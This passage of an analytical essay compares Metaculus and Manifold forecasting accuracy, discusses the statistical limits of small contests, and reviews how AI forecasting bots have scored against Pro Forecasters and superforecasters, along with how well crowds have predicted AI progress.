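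Metaculus's 99.5th percentile ranking does not depend on this dispute. In response to the 2023 result, Manifold users opened a market on whether their site would beat Metaculus in the 2024 contest, and the price was 18%. The market's creator thought Manifold had improved since early 2023, when it was much smaller, but also saw structural reasons for Metaculus's lead.

### Evidence from outside the contests

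A Metaculus employee compared the two sites on 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Averaged over the time each question was open, Metaculus's community prediction had a Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold's prices had 0.107 (lower is better). Metaculus was ahead on 48 questions, which would be very unlikely if the sites were equally good and the questions independent, since the expected number would be 32 with a standard deviation of 4. The community prediction doesn't weight users by past performance, so this lead doesn't depend on the formula Alexander described for 2023.

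The comparison still favoured Metaculus in some ways. All the questions came from its site, and the person running the bot had picked them by personal preference, with many about Ukraine. Metaculus also had far more forecasters per question, and some of the Manifold markets were stale. The employee pointed out that a trader could profit on Manifold by copying Metaculus's forecasts, so Metaculus's advantage might disappear once people knew about it.

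In a larger study, *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found no clear winner between prediction markets and "prediction polls", in which people state probabilities and a formula combines them, as on Metaculus. They used data from the geopolitical tournament that Tetlock's team won. In the final season, they ran each method with a small elite group, chosen from the top 2% of earlier forecasters, and with a group of other forecasters about three times as large. The elite groups were more accurate under both methods, while markets and polls were statistically tied. The polls had forecasters working in teams and used a more refined formula than a simple average, so the tie doesn't mean that markets are no better than simple averages.

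In a separate experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found that markets with an automated market maker were more accurate than markets that match buyers with sellers, especially when a question had few traders or had only just opened. They also cite earlier work in which polls beat buyer-seller markets when the outcome was months away, but were roughly level with them in the last few weeks. The annual contests take nearly all their forecasts months ahead, when buyer-seller markets did worst against polls.

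Given these findings, the type of market probably doesn't explain Metaculus's lead over Manifold. The lead more likely came from who took part and, in 2023, from the extra weight Metaculus gave to forecasters with good records.

### How much one contest can show

The Entropic Thoughts blogger's record against Metaculus's aggregate in 2025, closer on 13 of 32 questions, is weak evidence that the aggregate is better. If the two were equally good, the expected number would be 16, with a standard deviation of:

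√(32 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.83

Thirteen is 1.06 standard deviations below 16, the number expected from an even split. Someone exactly as good as the aggregate would be closer on 13 or fewer of the 32 questions almost one time in five. If the aggregate is closer on 19 of every 32 questions, the result would be two standard deviations from an even split only after about 114 questions, more than three contests of this length.

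Counting questions ignores the size of the errors, but the Brier scores also depend on a few answers. The gap between 0.17 and 0.21 adds up to about 1.3 points over 32 questions. The blogger scored worse than the aggregate by more than 0.15 points on each of four questions, including one about whether Elon Musk would stop advising Donald Trump and be publicly criticized by him. On three others, the blogger did better by more than 0.15 each. One of those three asked whether any of five named technology companies would accept cryptocurrency. The blogger reasoned that even if 5% of large technology companies started accepting it, there was only a 23% chance that at least one of the five would.

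These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and many are not. Correlation between questions limits how much a contest can show, just as correlation between forecasters' errors limits the benefit of averaging their forecasts. By the same formula, 32 questions whose results have a correlation of only 0.05 provide about as much information as 12.5 independent ones.

In 2023, entrants on average gave a 33% chance to Russia capturing Zaporizhzhia, 44% to Ukraine capturing Luhansk and 34% to Ukraine capturing Sevastopol. None of the three cities changed hands, so anyone who expected a stalemate did well on all three questions. Bitcoin's rise from about $16,500 to $43,000 during the year also settled two linked questions: whether its price would rise at all and whether it would pass $30,000.

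Links between questions also weaken the evidence from the markets' lead in 2022. If all 58 questions are treated as independent, the 5.4-point lead has a standard error of about 2.6, so it is about two standard errors from zero. If the five questions about the Dow, inflation and interest rates are counted as one result, and the three about Congress as another, the standard error rises to about 3.5 and the lead is only 1.5 standard errors from zero.

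Elections are an extreme case because one polling error can affect many races, which makes their results highly correlated. First Sigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* found that Manifold was more accurate than the other prediction markets in the 2022 US midterms because its prices were closer to the forecasts of the polling site FiveThirtyEight. Given the correlation, beating rival markets on dozens of those races is closer to one success than to dozens.

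## AI programs as entrants and AI progress as a subject

Bots have competed in the contests since 2025, which gives some evidence of how well AI can forecast. A few questions are about AI itself, and they test how well a crowd predicts AI progress. A bot that forecasts inflation and elections well may still misjudge what the next AI models will do.

### Two bots near the top in 2025

According to Astral Codex Ten, GreeneiBot2 came 9th in the 2025 contest and metac-o1+asknews came 11th. Both finished in the top 0.4%, whether the field had 2,975 or 4,557 entrants.

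Metaculus runs the second bot, which is named after its two main parts, OpenAI's model o1 and the news search service AskNews. Metaculus uses the same simple procedure for all its in-house bots. The program searches for news about a question and puts the results, some background and the rules for settling the question into a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes instructions to write down how much time is left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives a probability. The program runs this prompt five times and submits a combination of the answers.

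Combining runs helps for the same reason that averaging people's forecasts does, but five runs of one model on the same news probably share many of their errors. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, combines different models instead, and includes xAI's Grok because its forecasts correlate less with the others'. Among 19 prizewinning bot makers Metaculus surveyed in 2025, those who combined several forecasts scored about 1,800 points more on average than those who didn't, in a tournament where the best adjusted score was about 6,300. The sample is small, and makers who combine forecasts may also do other things better.

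GreeneiBot2 is more elaborate. Its maker told Metaculus that it runs several kinds of search in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines multiple runs. The maker was describing a later version than the one in the contest, because the version described uses GPT-5, which OpenAI had not released in January 2025.

Ninth place doesn't show that GreeneiBot2 forecasts better than 99.7% of the entrants. Luck affects bots' ranks as much as people's, and Metaculus warns that the more individuals it compares, the more likely luck is to put one of them in the wrong place. Alexander also named only the two highest-ranked bots and didn't say how many entered. Skipping a question earns zero peer points, so a program that answers every question has an advantage over people who answer only a handful. In Metaculus's summer 2025 Cup, a bot running Google's Gemini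 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551. But only 51 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 37th among those.

Both bots have other good results, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GreeneiBot2 came third in Metaculus's bot tournament at the end of 2024 and won the one in spring 2026. Metaculus's o1 bot won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025. That quarter, however, a team of Pro Forecasters beat a team of the best bots by a wide margin, so a bot could finish near the top of a large field of blog readers and still forecast much worse than professionals.

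### Bots against Pro Forecasters

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson 2026) reports a more careful comparison from the spring 2026 round of Metaculus's bot tournaments. In that round, 173 bots answered 297 questions. Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of them, which Metaculus had picked more or less at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that time and could not see the Pros' answers.

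Metaculus then combined the forecasts on each side, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The human team was all ten Pros. The bot team was the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so no bot could join the team through luck on the questions that counted. The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

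The bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. If the Pros gave 60% to an event that happened, a bot forecast of 59.3% would score −1.25. If the two teams were equally good, the Pros would lead by at least this much about one time in four (p = 0.247).

The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, which would be unlikely if each side had an even chance of winning each question. The average was nearly level because many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros'. The bots were ahead on numerical questions (+3.47) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), the main kind in the annual contests. Metaculus cautions that these samples are small.

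The next round was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score as −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a 95% interval of roughly six points in each direction, so either team could still be several points better.

| Round | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
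| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

The bots' results show no clear improvement over the first four rounds. Metaculus suggested that this may be because the Pros had learned to work as a team and because it had added numerical and multiple-choice questions in 2025, which were hard for bots. The bots may still have been improving. Metaculus's own GPT-4o bot fell from 4th place to 82nd of 96 over those rounds as newer models entered, although Metaculus notes that ranks also change when competitors join late or drop out.

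Individual results were consistent with the team scores. In the second quarter of 2025, every Pro beat every bot. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring 2026, and four did in summer.

Larger teams of bots did worse. In summer, a team of the top ten scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Selecting good forecasters seems to matter even more for bots than it did for people in the annual contests. Many bots run on the same few models, so a weaker bot probably adds little information that a better one lacks.

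### Bots against crowds and markets

Metaculus's community prediction is harder to beat than most individual people. At the end of 2024 it would have come second in the bot tournament, according to Metaculus. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used two quarters of Metaculus data and found that the best models' Brier scores "ostensibly" beat the human crowd's but were significantly worse than the experts'.

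Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that, by May 2026, Metaculus's figures showed ordinary models approaching the community prediction. Those models lacked the extra software that specialised bots use to organise research. Metaculus had estimated that this software was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. If that estimate is right, the best bots have probably passed the community prediction. The 2025 contest can't confirm this, because Alexander did not report where Metaculus's combined forecast would have ranked.

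Heavily traded prediction markets may be harder to beat. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose forecasts were worse than market prices on questions from such markets. Combining the system's forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, so the forecasts contained some information that the prices did not reflect.

Bots and people also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus users then put a 15% chance on a bot winning the summer Cup. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a bot did win, for the first time. One Cup has about as many questions as one annual contest, so its results are about as noisy. Shortly before the summer Cup ended, de Neufville (2026),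 in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, likened such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and bots then held five of the top ten places.

### Whether bots have overtaken people on schedule

When Alexander announced the 2025 winners, he cited work by the Forecasting Research Institute suggesting that bots would overtake humans in late 2026. The institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions that have not yet resolved and compares them with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best model trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points and that models had improved by 0.015 points in the previous year. Extending that trend, the paper projects only parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

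The institute announced parity early, in July 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41 for the best one, made by Cassi AI. The institute added that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, and it compares them with AI forecasts on newer questions using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

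Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair given the evidence that teamwork helps. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. In an earlier test by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

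Dominus (2026) checked ForecastBench's market questions, where entrants are given the current market price. Among the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 had done worse than the price by 11 August, and none had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their near tie is therefore weak evidence of which would forecast better without seeing a price.

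Metaculus's tournaments avoid the outdated baseline because live Pros answer the same questions as the bots. These tournaments also show a near tie. The institute's date for parity looks about right, but as of the summer round, no comparison with a strong human team had shown bots clearly ahead, so bots had not overtaken humans in the way Alexander described.

Alexander concluded in July that the best bots and the best people were too close to separate. He also discussed a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance decides so much and people are already near the limit. A tie fits their view, but it could also be a brief stage before bots pull ahead, and only later rounds can show which is true.

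### How well crowds have forecast AI

The contests offer little evidence on how well crowds forecast AI progress. One question in the 2024 contest was *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024), which refers to a site that hosts programming competitions. Metaculus records the crowd's forecast as 1%, and the question resolved No, but anyone who expected no change would have done just as well.

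Other questions were more about people and policy than AI's abilities. The 2025 contest asked whether any rationalist, effective altruist or AI safety researcher would appear on Joe Rogan's podcast. The Entropic Thoughts blogger did badly on it, partly because they forgot that "AI safety researcher" would become a more common job title. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes a question, apparently from the 2026 contest, about whether the US will enact an AI safety statute or executive order that year. That question can't resolve No until the year ends.

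A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. When the institute published its review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

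| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster progress in language models than people expected could explain all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

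Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, also found errors in both directions. He analysed 69 resolved questions, mostly by checking where the true value fell within Metaculus's forecast range. If forecasts are unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across the range over many questions. Prieto found no bias across all the questions combined, but only because Metaculus's underestimates of progress on benchmarks offset its overestimates of computing power and the number of research papers.

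Prieto attributed the largest errors in forecasts of computing power to the pandemic and cryptocurrency mining, which temporarily raised the price of graphics chips. He was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but he expected them to have learned from it.

Metaculus's forecasts on the AI questions in Prieto's sample also scored worse than its forecasts on other numerical questions, averaging 0.70 against 2.17 (higher is better). Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus replied that this comparison was somewhat unfair, because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known.

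### From one-year questions to distant ones

Prieto found no sign that forecasts about two years ahead were less accurate than those less than a year ahead. That gives some reason to think the contests' results hold over slightly longer periods, but it isn't evidence about the decades that many AI forecasts cover.

Long-range questions give forecasters little feedback. Entrants in the annual contests learn a few dozen answers every year and can correct bad habits, but three years after the existential-risk tournament, more than three quarters of its questions were still open, and the next batch will not resolve until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who did well on the early questions held distinctive views about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-range accuracy can't be used to decide whose long-range estimate to trust.

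Long-range forecasters may also share a wrong assumption, and averaging can't remove an error that most of them share. Suppose half of a group had given the Olympiad result 1% and the other half 3.6%, for an average of 2.3%. The members' squared errors would average 0.9547, and the averaged forecast's squared error would be 0.9545. In the existential-risk tournament as a whole, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals, because people's errors differed on many questions. Extremizing, which moves a forecast further from 50%, would make a shared error worse. The factor of 1.55 that Neyman and Marks used would change 2.3% to 0.3%.

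One assumption that can do this damage is that little will change. It works well over short periods. Two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament resolved No, and in the existential-risk tournament a formula that always predicted no change did better than individual forecasters. Metaculus also recommends this assumption in the prompt for its own bots. Over ten or twenty years of fast technical progress, it could lead people and bots to make the same mistake.

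Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence on distant questions. Alexander asked two bots for the chance that the rate of colds in the US will halve by 2040, and got 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. All three forecasts may be right, but the forecasters had access to much the same published research, and nobody can score the forecasts for years. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also pointed out that AI experts had predicted AI's course better than superforecasters had. When the bots put the chance of a verified US–China treaty to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%, he decided that the question was too unusual for the bots' record to count for much.

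Unclear definitions are another source of error. One question in the existential-risk tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%, but the answer depends on how Bostrom defines the term and whether he is willing to make a statement, as well as on the technology.

RyanBeck also asked on Metaculus when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts. In October 2025, the crowd's median answer was January 2031. Within a year, a bot had won the Metaculus Cup, but a team of Pros still had a lead over a team of bots that was not statistically significant. The crowd's date was years too late if the Cup win counts as beating humans, but it may not be if bots have to beat the Pros.
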